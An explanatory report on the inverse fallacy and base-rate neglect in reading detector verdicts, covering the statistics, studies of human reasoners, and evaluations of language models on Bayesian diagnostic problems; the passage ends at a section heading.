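# The inverse fallacy in how language models read their tools and detectors

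## What a detector's verdict says and what it does not

A detector is anything that issues a verdict on whether some condition holds, such as a pregnancy test, a spam filter, a burglar alarm or a program that flags essays as AI-written. Two numbers describe how far to trust one. Sensitivity is how often the detector fires when the condition is present. Predictive value is how often the detector is right once it has fired. The two can be very different. People confuse them so often that the mistake has a name, the inverse fallacy. Language models now read the output of detectors and act on it, and they may make the same mistake.

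### How a verdict reaches a language model

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with incomplete information, describes the standard template, in which developers run the model repeatedly over a growing text log of its past actions and observations.

The model requests tools but does not run them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for Claude models. The developer sends the user's message with a list of available tools, and the model answers with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The developer's code then runs the tool and sends the output back in a new message, along with the conversation so far. This repeats until the model stops asking for tools. If the developer wrote the tool, the model receives the schema (a formal description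 of the tool and its inputs) and the result, but not the code.

A tool's result is usually a piece of text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* uses the example "15 degrees", which doesn't indicate how good the thermometer is. Developers can attach an error flag, but it is meant for a tool that failed to run, such as a weather service that is down. It doesn't help when the service runs normally but reports a temperature that is wrong by ten degrees.

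A tool's definition rarely includes its error rates. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition includes a name, a display title, a description, icons, schemas for input and output, and optional annotations about behaviour. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the standard annotations as a title and four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed domain. There is no standard field for how often the output is right. A developer could write error rates into the description, which the agent software copies into the model's context as prose, but descriptions are often poor. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li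 and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade 856 descriptions from 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1%, with unstated limitations among the most common.

A detector's verdict tends to come with no supporting information, and much of the field has treated it as true. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) observes that agent frameworks commonly assume a tool's response accurately reports what happened. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks for a similar assumption, since web searches, code executors and models working as sub-agents can all return plausible but wrong results.

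### Returns as noisy signals

The same arithmetic applies to a search hit and a server alert because both are signals that depend on the truth without being fully determined by it. They differ in the condition being detected and in what counts as firing.

| Signal | Condition | The detector fires when | A false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hit | A claim is true | The search returns a page asserting it | A page asserts a false claim |
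| Medical test | The patient has the disease | The result is positive | A healthy patient tests positive |
| Verifier's verdict | An answer or piece of work is correct | The verifier passes it | Wrong work passes |
| Anomaly alert | Something is wrong with the system | The alert goes off | Normal activity triggers the alert |

A verifier fires when it accepts the work, so a false positive is a bug it missed. Of the four, search fits this description least well. Nobody publishes a false-positive rate for a search engine, and the rate would vary from claim to claim, because a popular falsehood brings up plenty of pages that assert it. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists noisy and adversarial text in search results among the persistent problems of agents. Even without exact rates, an agent can ask how likely a page would have been to turn up if the claim were false.

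### A table of counts

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. Suppose an instructor runs it on 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The following terms are each a ratio of two numbers in this table. The *base rate* is the share of all the cases examined that have the condition, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The *sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition on which the detector fires, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of cases without the condition on which it fires, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The *specificity* is one minus the false-positive rate, or 95%.

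Sensitivity, specificity and the false-positive rate are all read down a column of the table. They give the chance of a verdict when we already know who wrote the essay. An instructor with a flagged essay wants to know who wrote it, which means reading across a row. AI wrote 95 of the 590 flagged essays, so a flag is right about 16% of the time. This is the *positive predictive value*. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged essays that humans wrote, which is 9,405 out of 9,410, or 99.95%. It is this high largely because humans wrote 99% of all the essays.

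Bayes' rule, the general formula for getting from columns to rows, falls out of a single cell. There are two ways to arrive at the 95 essays in the top left corner. One can take the 100 AI-written essays and multiply by the share that the detector flags, or take the 590 flagged essays and multiply by the share that AI wrote. The products must be equal. Dividing both by 10,000 turns the counts into probabilities, and writing P(AI | flag) for the probability that AI wrote an essay given that the detector flagged it, this gives

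P(flag) × P(AI | flag) = P(AI) × P(flag | AI)

and therefore

P(AI | flag) = P(flag | AI) × P(AI) / P(flag).

De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gets the same result from the product rule of probability, which is this argument with the essays taken out. The denominator is the share of all essays that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. Spelling it out gives the formula in Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, a short note for doctors:

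positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

The all-clear has a matching formula:

negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − base rate)) / (specificity × (1 − base rate) + (1 − sensitivity) × base rate).

By Bayes' rule, P(AI | flag) equals P(flag | AI) multiplied by the fraction P(AI) / P(flag). The further this fraction is from one, the more the two conditional probabilities differ, according to Graham Elliott's course notes at UC San Diego. In the essay example, AI wrote 1% of the essays and the detector flags 5.9% of all essays, so P(flag | AI) is 95% but P(AI | flag) is only about 16%, smaller by a factor of nearly six.

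Now suppose AI wrote half of the 10,000 essays. The same detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 AI-written essays and 250 of the 5,000 others, so 95% of the flagged essays are AI-written. This predictive value equals the detector's sensitivity because the share of essays flagged and the share written by AI are both 50%, which makes their ratio one. Someone who mistook the sensitivity for the predictive value would get the right answer by luck, so a quiz that used only this detector at a 50% base rate could not catch the mistake.

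### The odds form

There is a second way to write Bayes' rule that is easier to use in one's head. Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not, so a base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If one writes Bayes' rule once for "AI-written" and once for "human-written" and divides the first by the second, the awkward P(flag) cancels:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate).

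The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it as how many times more likely patients with the disease are to get a particular result than patients without it. For the essay detector it is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Multiplying by 19 turns odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 99, which is 19 chances in 118, or 16% again. At a base rate of 50%, the odds go from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

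Deeks and Altman stress that each result has its own likelihood ratio. For the all-clear, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.95, or one nineteenth, which lowers the odds that AI wrote the essay from 1:99 to 1:1,881.

What makes this form useful is that it keeps the detector and the population apart. The likelihood ratio depends on the detector's error rates, the starting odds depend on the pile of essays, and one can change either without redoing the other. For Schnell's detector:

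| Base rate | Alarm is right | All-clear is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 99.95% |
| 5% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 68% |

The bottom row is easy to forget. When the condition is common it is the all-clear that becomes doubtful.

The same is true of real tests. Altman and Bland use a study of liver scans in which 75% of the patients had abnormal livers. The scan had a modest likelihood ratio of 2.41, but an abnormal scan was right 88% of the time, mostly because the odds were already 3 to 1 before anyone was scanned. In a clinic where only 25% of patients had the abnormality, an abnormal scan would be right 45% of the time. They also warn that although a high likelihood ratio shows that a test may be useful, a positive result does not necessarily mean the disease is probably there.

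The false-positive rate deserves as much attention as the base rate. De Vries describes a medical test with the same sensitivity as the essay detector, 95%, and the same base rate, 1%, but a false-positive rate of 15%. A positive result from that test is right about 6% of the time. Someone who knew only the sensitivity and the base rate could not distinguish the medical test from the essay detector.

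Likelihood ratios also multiply, but only if the detectors' errors are independent, meaning that a human-written essay that one detector wrongly flags is no more likely than any other human-written essay to be flagged by the other. If a second, independent detector with a ratio of 19 flags the same essay, the odds go from 19 to 99 up to 361 to 99, or about 78%. Running the same deterministic program twice adds no evidence. Ten web pages that all copied one press release add no more evidence than one of them, so an agent that counts search hits can overestimate its evidence.

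### What "95% accurate" leaves out

"95% accurate" is just the sort of phrase a developer might put in a tool description. It could be a statement of sensitivity, or of specificity, or of both. A hopeful reader will take it to mean that 95% of alarms are right. Read literally, it is the share of all verdicts that are right, alarms and all-clears together:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate).

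A test's accuracy also depends on the base rate. Eisenberg, in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, points out that accuracy lies between the test's sensitivity and specificity, and is exactly midway between them when half the patients have the disease. When the disease is very rare or very common, the figure can be close to worthless. A program that never flags anything would be 99% accurate on the instructor's 10,000 essays, four points higher than Schnell's detector, despite finding nothing.

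Suppose the developer measured accuracy on a test set that was half AI-written and half human-written. All three of these detectors would then earn the same description:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy at a 50% base rate | Alarm is right at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 95% | 9% |

When an agent reads that a detector is "95% accurate" and then sees a flag, the flag could be certain to be correct, or such flags could be wrong ten times out of eleven.

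A percentage attached to a single case is even harder to interpret. Schnell imagines an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" on a screen. The figure might be the probability that AI wrote the essay, as most people would assume, but it could also be the share of sentences that look machine-made, a percentile against some reference collection, or a raw model score rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Even if it is a probability, the developer had to assume a base rate to compute it. A detector tuned on equal numbers of human and AI texts will give inaccurate probabilities in a classroom where AI essays are rarer or more common.

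Error rates measured on one kind of text may also not hold for another. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all human-written, and found an average false-positive rate of 61.3%. At that rate, even a detector that catches every AI-written text has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, so a flag is very weak evidence. Those detectors are now old, and another group, which built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions exam, reported near-perfect separation and no sign of bias against non-native writers. The results are compatible because a false-positive rate applies to a detector on a particular kind of text.

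The company Workado advertised an AI-text detector with, in the words of the Federal Register (2025), "over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text". In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint alleging that Workado's model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. The complaint cited independent tests that put the model's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%. The FTC's final order bars the company from making effectiveness claims without competent and reliable evidence. Even the 53% figure combines both kinds of error, so readers cannot tell from it how often the detector missed AI text and how often it flagged human writing as AI.

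To interpret "95% accurate", a reader needs the sensitivity and the false-positive rate as separate numbers, and needs to know what kind of cases the developer measured them on and what counted as the condition. What counts can be unclear. Schnell asks whether an essay is "AI-written" if a person wrote every sentence from a machine's outline, or if a machine corrected the grammar. A detector's error rates have no meaning until somebody decides how to classify such cases.

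A tool's developer could supply all of that, but not the base rate, which depends on the cases the agent is examining now and how they were chosen. An instructor who checks only the essays that already look suspicious faces a higher base rate than one who checks the whole class. If AI wrote one in ten of the suspicious essays, and the detector's error rates stay the same for them, a flag that was right 16% of the time is now right 68% of the time.

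## The inverse fallacy and the errors that resemble it

An instructor reads that a detector flags 95% of AI-written essays, sees it flag an essay, and concludes that the essay is 95% likely to be AI-written. This is the inverse fallacy, the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence given the condition as the probability of the condition given the evidence. Psychologists and lawyers have many names for it, and *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (Franco, 2007) lists several, including the conversion error, the Fisherian algorithm and the prosecutor's fallacy.

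Other mistakes can produce the same wrong answer or a similar one, so a single wrong answer is often not enough to tell which mistake an instructor made. An instructor who mixed up two probabilities needs to be told that they are different, while one who understood the question but forgot that AI wrote few of the essays needs a reminder about the base rate.

### When the two probabilities are equal

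As the essay example showed, the predictive value equals the sensitivity when alarms are exactly as frequent as the condition. By Bayes' rule, this is the only way it can happen, unless the detector never catches anything. Every alarm is either a hit or a false alarm, and every case of the condition is either a hit or a miss. The hits appear on both sides, so the requirement comes down to having as many false alarms as misses:

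false-positive rate × (1 − base rate) = (1 − sensitivity) × base rate.

Even an excellent detector can fail to meet this requirement, though a poor one may meet it by chance. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes a rapid coronavirus test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If 1,000 of 10,000 people are infected, the test finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 180 others. That makes 980 positive results for 1,000 infections, and a positive result is right 81.6% of the time. A doctor who gave the sensitivity as the chance that a positive result is right would be off by less than two percentage points. If only 5 of the 10,000 are infected, the test finds 4 of them and wrongly flags about 200 people, so a positive result is right 2% of the time and the doctor's answer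 of 80% is 40 times the correct figure.

The inverse fallacy can also make someone trust an alarm too little. Suppose 10% of cases have a condition, and a detector fires on 60% of those cases and 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 cases, it fires on 60 of the 100 with the condition and 18 of the 900 without it. An alarm is therefore right 60 times out of 78, or 77% of the time, but someone who commits the fallacy will put the figure at 60%. Most textbook examples involve a rare disease and a sensitive test, which makes the fallacy look like a general tendency to trust detectors too much.

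### In court and in statistics

The prosecutor's fallacy usually involves the false-positive rate. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, imagines a purse snatching in a city of two million people. An eyewitness reports that the thief had red hair and brown eyes, and a database shows 200 matching residents. The police charge one of them. An innocent resident has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the description. A prosecutor who treats that as the defendant's chance of being innocent has swapped the conditional probabilities. If the thief is one of the 200 and there is no other evidence, the defendant's chance of being innocent is 199 in 200.

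In detector terms, this prosecutor has mistaken the false-positive rate for the chance that a given alarm is false, so their confidence in the alarm equals the specificity. Someone who inverts the sensitivity instead mistakes it for the chance that a given alarm is true. Sensitivity and specificity are both 95% for Schnell's essay detector, but they can differ widely in other detectors.

Cuellar also describes a version that can arise when experts report likelihood ratios, as forensic authorities now recommend. In an example loosely based on a real murder case, the police find a zipper pull in the defendant's yard that matches the victim's jacket. Cuellar guesses that there were 505 million zipper pulls in the state and that 5 million of them would match. A match is therefore about 101 times as likely if the pull came from the jacket as if it didn't. A juror might conclude that the odds are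 101 to 1 that it came from the jacket. But the odds before the comparison were 1 to 505 million, so they are now about 1 to 5 million. Cuellar calls this the prosecutor's fallacy too, but it is a different mistake, because the juror has left out the base rate without swapping any probabilities.

Readers of scientific papers invert p-values in the same way. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Many people take a p-value of 0.05 to mean a 5% chance that there is no effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, 100 of which are true. Their studies detect 80% of real effects, and they announce a finding whenever p is below 0.05. They will announce 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of their findings are false.

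### The number each error produces

*Base-rate neglect* means giving the base rate too little weight, or none. Someone who neglects it completely may still understand the question perfectly well. They compare how readily an alarm arises with the condition and without it, and stop there:

likelihoods-only answer = sensitivity / (sensitivity + false-positive rate).

Ignoring the base rate gives the answer that would be right if the condition were present in half of all cases. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, compares this answer with the inverse answer on a problem by David Eddy. In the problem, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. The reader must say how likely cancer is after a positive mammogram. The right answer is 7.8%. Ignoring the base rate gives 89%, and the inverse fallacy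 gives 80%.

Some people may subtract the false-positive rate from the sensitivity. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians sometimes give "the difference between sensitivity and specificity" as the predictive value. The phrase probably refers to this subtraction, since the paper's example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the difference as worded would be negative.

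The table compares the answers for a version of Eddy's problem with a rounded false-positive rate and for the cautious detector described above.

| Answer | Sensitivity 80%, false-positive rate 10%, base rate 1% | Sensitivity 60%, false-positive rate 2%, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 7.5% | 77% |
| Sensitivity (inverse fallacy) | 80% | 60% |
| Likelihoods only (complete base-rate neglect) | 89% | 97% |
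| Sensitivity minus false-positive rate | 70% | 58% |
| Specificity (inverted false-positive rate) | 90% | 98% |

The rounded version of Eddy's problem separates the errors less well than it seems to. Many people who neglect the base rate presumably still give it some weight. Someone who reasoned correctly from a base rate of one in three, instead of one in a hundred, would answer exactly 80%, which is the same answer the inverse fallacy gives.

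The cautious detector avoids this difficulty. Giving the base rate too little weight pulls it towards 50%, which can only raise the answer from the correct 77% towards 97%, so base-rate neglect can't explain an answer of 60%. But 60% is close to the 58% that subtraction gives, so a researcher would want to use both problems.

### The taxi-cab problem

The best-known problem in this literature is the worst one for telling the errors apart. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who made base-rate neglect famous, asked people for the probability that a cab in a hit-and-run accident was Blue. The accident happened at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness says the cab was Blue. As *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* quotes the problem, the court tested the witness on a sample of cabs, half Blue and half Green, and the witness identified each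 colour correctly 80% of the time.

Out of 100 cabs, the witness would say "Blue" for 12 of the 15 Blue ones and 17 of the 85 Green ones. The probability that a cab the witness calls Blue is Blue is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. Most people said more than 50%, according to Franco, and some said more than 80%.

An answer of 80% could come from either the inverse fallacy or a likelihoods-only calculation. The witness says "Blue" for 80% of Blue cabs and 20% of Green cabs, so the likelihoods-only answer is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20), which is also 80%. The two errors give the same answer whenever the share of real cases a detector misses equals the share of other cases it wrongly flags, because the denominator is then one. Schnell's essay detector problem, where the corresponding rates are 95% and 5%, can't show which error someone made either.

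In the court's sample, where half the cabs were Blue, the witness was indeed right 80% of the time when saying "Blue". Someone who applies that figure to the city's cabs is using a real predictive value in a population where it doesn't hold, which is a different error from confusing the two conditional probabilities.

### Physicians, students and lions

Casscells and colleagues put a similar question to 20 interns, 20 fourth-year medical students and 20 attending physicians at Harvard teaching hospitals. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, report that only 18% gave the right answer, which is about 2%. The question didn't include the test's sensitivity, which respondents had to assume was 100%, so nobody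 could have reached a wrong answer by repeating that figure from the question.

Mike and Hazzan turned this into a question about a program that never misses a photo of a lion but also flags 5% of other photos. They gave it to 98 people taking introductory machine-learning courses, and 39% chose the right answer from a list. The most common wrong answer was 95%, chosen by 32%. Mike and Hazzan attribute the mistakes to base-rate neglect. Using only the likelihoods does give about 95%, but 95% is also the specificity and the result of subtracting 5% from 100%. Someone who mistook the sensitivity for its inverse would have answered 100%, which was not on the list.

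Eddy's results are more informative about the inverse fallacy. Mandel reports that most of the physicians put the chance of cancer at 70% to 80%, roughly ten times too high, and Franco reports that about 95% of them answered near the sensitivity. The likelihoods-only answer of 89% is outside the 70% to 80% range, while subtraction gives 70%, at its lower end. Franco adds that experiments by Hammerton in 1973 and Liu in 1975 found median answers almost equal to the sensitivity stated in the problem.

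Mandel's more basic objection is that problems like these never ask what the participant believed before the test result came in. The base rate for all 40-year-old women may not suit a particular woman with several risk factors, and a doctor could reasonably start from a higher probability. But to reach 80% on Eddy's problem, the doctor would have to start from about one in three, which would be a strange assumption about a routine screening.

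Medical training has not eliminated these mistakes. Hefter and colleagues gave eight diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 psychology and medical students. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants answered incorrectly, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents. The researchers marked answers only as right or wrong, so the scores don't show how many participants gave the test's sensitivity as their answer.

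### How an experiment could separate the errors

A researcher can do better with a *factorial* design, in which each participant gets many problems that cover every combination of values for the three numbers. The researcher can then compare answers to problems that differ in only one number.

| Sensitivity, false-positive rate, base rate | Right answer | Inverse | Likelihoods only | Subtraction |
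|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 1% | 7.5% | 80% | 89% | 70% |
| 80%, 10%, **20%** | 67% | 80% | 89% | 70% |
| 80%, **40%**, 1% | 2% | 80% | 67% | 40% |
| **50%**, 10%, 1% | 4.8% | 50% | 83% | 40% |

People who commit the inverse fallacy change their answers only when the sensitivity changes. People who ignore the base rate change theirs when either the sensitivity or the false-positive rate changes. So do people who subtract the false-positive rate from the sensitivity, but by different amounts. The correct answer depends on both of these rates and the base rate.

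Varying the base rate and the false-positive rate together gives a further check. Raising the false-positive rate from 10% to 40% lowers the right answer by about 5 points when the base rate is 1%, and by 33 points when it is 20%. Someone who subtracts will lower their answer by 30 points in both cases. The researcher should avoid detectors with equal error rates, for the reason given in the taxi-cab problem, and detectors with perfect sensitivity, which makes three of the wrong answers to the lion question nearly the same. The researcher should also avoid a base rate of 50%, which hides base-rate neglect completely.

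Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, came close to this design. They recruited 28 radiologists at two annual conferences and showed each one 20 combinations of a base rate, a sensitivity, a false-positive rate and a verdict from an imaginary cancer-detection program, but no mammogram. The radiologists' estimates of the probability of cancer were too high by 30 points on average. When the program's sensitivity was 100%, an all-clear ruled out cancer, but they still tended to put the probability above zero.

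Whether the base rate was 0.5% or 5% had no significant effect on the radiologists' estimates, but the false-positive rate, which ranged from 5% to 95%, had a large one. People who were only repeating the sensitivity would have ignored the false-positive rate, so the inverse fallacy cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also compared statistical models of the answers and concluded that base-rate neglect could not fully explain them either. Their experiment was better suited to studying the false-positive rate than the sensitivity, which was always 95% or 100%.

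Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, repeated the exercise with 23 volunteers and four scenarios: a cancer detector, a breathalyzer and two versions of a drone looking for snipers. Only the last experiment varied the sensitivity. In the cancer scenario, the base rate accounted for 2% of the variation that their statistical model could explain, while the detector's result accounted for 48%. No single factor accounted for more than 53% in any scenario. They conclude that people's errors have several causes, and that the mix depends on the problem.

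That conclusion is plausible, but the analysis supports it only weakly. Branch and Hegdé counted a factor as overweighted if it contributed more than an equal share, and underweighted if it contributed less. Bayes' rule doesn't give the factors equal shares, so a perfect reasoner could fail this test. Branch and Hegdé also pooled all the volunteers' answers. If some people consistently made one error and others consistently made another, the pooled data would look as though individuals were mixing the two.

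Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, modelled each participant separately. They were also responding to a different weakness of the older studies, nearly all of which had used very low base rates, high sensitivities and low false-positive rates. Base-rate neglect might have been limited to such problems. They tested a much wider range and still found it, although people varied a great deal. One group ignored the base rate almost entirely and another took almost full account of it, so an average over the two would describe hardly anyone.

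A model based on Bayes' rule best fitted the group that took account of the base rate, and a *linear-additive* model best fitted the others. In a linear-additive model, a person weights each number and adds the results, with the false-positive rate counting against the condition. The inverse fallacy is the case where the sensitivity gets all the weight, and subtraction is the case where the sensitivity and the false-positive rate get equal and opposite weights. Stengard and colleagues found little evidence that people followed simple rules of thumb, which counts against the idea that most of them just repeat the sensitivity.

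### Which error causes the other

Researchers disagree about whether base-rate neglect causes the inverse fallacy or results from it. Part of the disagreement is over labels. In *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, Elsaesser (2013) describes a drug test that detects 90% of users. He says that someone who concludes a positive result is 90% likely to be right has neglected the base rate. By this report's definitions, that person has committed the inverse fallacy.

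Researchers also disagree about what causes the inverse fallacy. Some, including Kahneman and Tversky according to Franco, hold that it results from a general tendency to undervalue base rates. Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, suggests that people undervalue them because they rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant dominate. A witness's statement about this particular cab seems more relevant than a statistic about all the cabs in the city. Once people ignore the base rate, the witness's 80% is the obvious number to report.

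The best evidence for this camp comes from problems that give no figure for sensitivity. Elsaesser recounts that Kahneman and Tversky's participants used base rates correctly when they had no other information, but effectively ignored them after reading a description of the person, even a completely uninformative one. Nobody had told them how often the description would fit members of each group, so they could not have mistaken that figure for the answer. The other camp could reply that participants judged how well the description fitted the group and gave that as the probability that the person belonged to it, which is an inversion without numbers. This reply is weaker for the uninformative description, which fits both groups equally.

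Koehler, Wolfe and others in the opposing camp argue that people who confuse the two probabilities have no reason to use the base rate, because they think they already have the answer. Franco describes an experiment in which Wolfe trained participants to distinguish the two conditional probabilities. Afterwards, they were less likely than an untrained group to neglect the base rate. We would expect this if the confusion leads to the neglect, though the training may also have made people more careful with such problems in general.

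Mandel explains that some of the tasks Villejoubert and Mandel (2002) used to study inversion gave the competing hypotheses equal base rates, so ignoring the base rates doesn't change the answer. People still made errors, and the inverse fallacy could explain the pattern.

*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* also reports two estimates from each of its 45 participants, the probability that a hypothesis was true given the evidence and the probability that it was false. These should add up to 100%, and they will even for someone who applies Bayes' rule with the wrong base rate. But if a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, someone who commits the inverse fallacy will respond to a positive result by giving 80% for the disease and 10% for its absence, a total of 90%. The participants' totals followed this pattern,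 which base-rate neglect cannot explain: they fell below 100% when the two stated rates added up to less than 100%, and rose above it when the rates added up to more.

Villejoubert and Mandel suggested that people confuse the two because they sound alike. Gugga and Corter (2014), in *Effects of Temporal and Causal Schemas on Probability Problem Solving*, found that the order of events matters too. They gave 123 graduate students a quiz shortly after a lesson on conditional probability and looked at how the students wrote down the probabilities stated in the problems. When a problem gave the probability of a later event given an earlier one, 14 students wrote it down wrongly, none of them by swapping the events. When it gave the probability of the earlier event given the later one, 29 got it wrong, 15 of them by swapping the events. Problems about causes and effects showed a similar but weaker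 difference.

A detector's sensitivity is the probability of a positive result given the disease. Its positive predictive value is the probability of the disease given a positive result, and Gugga and Corter's students tended to reverse conditional probabilities in this direction, from effect to cause. If people do the same with a question about a positive test, they may give the sensitivity instead without noticing.

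Neither camp can explain all of this evidence. People invert probabilities even when the base rates are equal, and they ignore base rates even when they have no stated probability to invert. The two errors can therefore occur separately, even if one often makes the other more likely.

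## Problems in which all the numbers are given

The most direct test for the inverse fallacy is to give a language model the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and ask how likely the condition is after an alarm. The model doesn't have to look up or estimate anything. If its answer is wrong, researchers can check whether it matches the number a known error would produce.

People find these problems hard. Hefter and colleagues cite a study by Gerd Gigerenzer and others in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got one about breast cancer wrong. Weak language models also failed them in 2023, but a study published in 2024 found that GPT-4 handled one properly more than nine times out of ten. These experiments show little sign that models repeat the sensitivity as their answer, partly because few of the experiments could have detected it.

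### The models of 2023

In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave twelve tasks from psychology, ten times each, to seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Claude 2 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. One task, which they label "inverse / conditional probability fallacy", is about an HIV test. The infection rate is 0.01%, the test detects every infection, and the false-positive rate is also 0.01%. Out of 10,000 people, one is infected and tests positive, and about one of the 9,999 uninfected people also tests positive, so a positive result is right about half the time.

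Despite its label, this problem can't show that a model has committed the inverse fallacy. Like the lion detector, the test never misses, so the inverse fallacy, base-rate neglect and subtraction all give answers of almost exactly 100%. A model that answers "almost certain" has mishandled the base rate, but we can't tell how from its answer. A correct answer is also hard to interpret, because it is 50%, which a model might say if it had no idea. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi partly guarded against this by grading the reasoning as well as the final answer.

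Across all twelve tasks, GPT-4 reached the right answer by sound reasoning in 69% of its responses, Claude 2 in 55%, GPT-3.5 in 29% and the smallest Llama 2 in 2.5%. Most of the wrong answers differed from the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error most often, in 22% of its responses, while GPT-4 made it in 4%.

The models made arithmetic mistakes, contradicted themselves, and sometimes worked out the right answer and then stated a different one. An odd number from a 2023 model may have been just a multiplication error. Hefter and colleagues write that people's errors on diagnostic problems, by contrast, come mainly from misunderstanding the problem's structure, and less from calculation. On the tasks that needed calculation, the two smaller Llama 2 models never reached a right answer by sound reasoning. Bard reached right answers more often by faulty reasoning (39%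 of responses) than by sound reasoning (20%), so scoring only the final answers would have overstated how well it reasoned.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also tried a version of the HIV problem that uses counts of people instead of percentages, which makes it easier for humans. This version was also easier for all the models except Llama 2. The HIV problem was the only task where the version that is easier for humans was also easier for models.

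The finding that models' errors are mostly unlike ours may not hold for later models. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave a series of OpenAI models questions with a tempting wrong answer. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's summary, small models mostly gave odd answers, larger ones gave the tempting one, and GPT-4 answered the great majority correctly. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave logic problems to 38 models and found a moderate correlation (0.36) between a model's strength and the share of its mistakes that a theory of human reasoning had predicted. Neither study concerned base rates, but together they suggest that a better model could make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them could look human.

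### A screening test at two base rates

In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on clinical cases designed to provoke ten biases. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that they wrote two versions of each case and had the models answer as 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience and location.

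GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases, often more strongly than real doctors. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of responses when the case gave survival rates, and in 12% when the same figures were restated as death rates. The one bias it did not show was base-rate neglect. GPT-4 was asked to interpret a positive viral screening test in two versions, which Petrova explains differed in how common the disease was. It corrected for false positives in 94% of responses to one version and 93% to the other.

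These percentages are shares of responses. If they were GPT-4's estimates of the chance of disease, two nearly equal numbers would mean that it ignored the base rate completely. According to Wang and Redelmeier's abstract, GPT-4 corrected for false positives, while according to Petrova, it correctly calculated the probability. A response that lowered the estimate by too little would fit the abstract's description but not Petrova's.

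If Petrova is right, the result is good evidence against the inverse fallacy in GPT-4, at least on this problem. A model that repeated the sensitivity would give the same answer whether the disease was common or rare, so it could not be right both times. But GPT-4 played all 500 imaginary clinicians, who answered the same pair of questions, and their characteristics made little difference to the answers. The experiment therefore measures how reliably GPT-4 solves this problem, not how many such problems it can solve.

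GPT-4 avoided only one bias, the one where a formula gives the answer. This may matter because no calculation can settle whether to recommend surgery, so the wording of the case can influence the recommendation more.

### Wrong answers that point to an error

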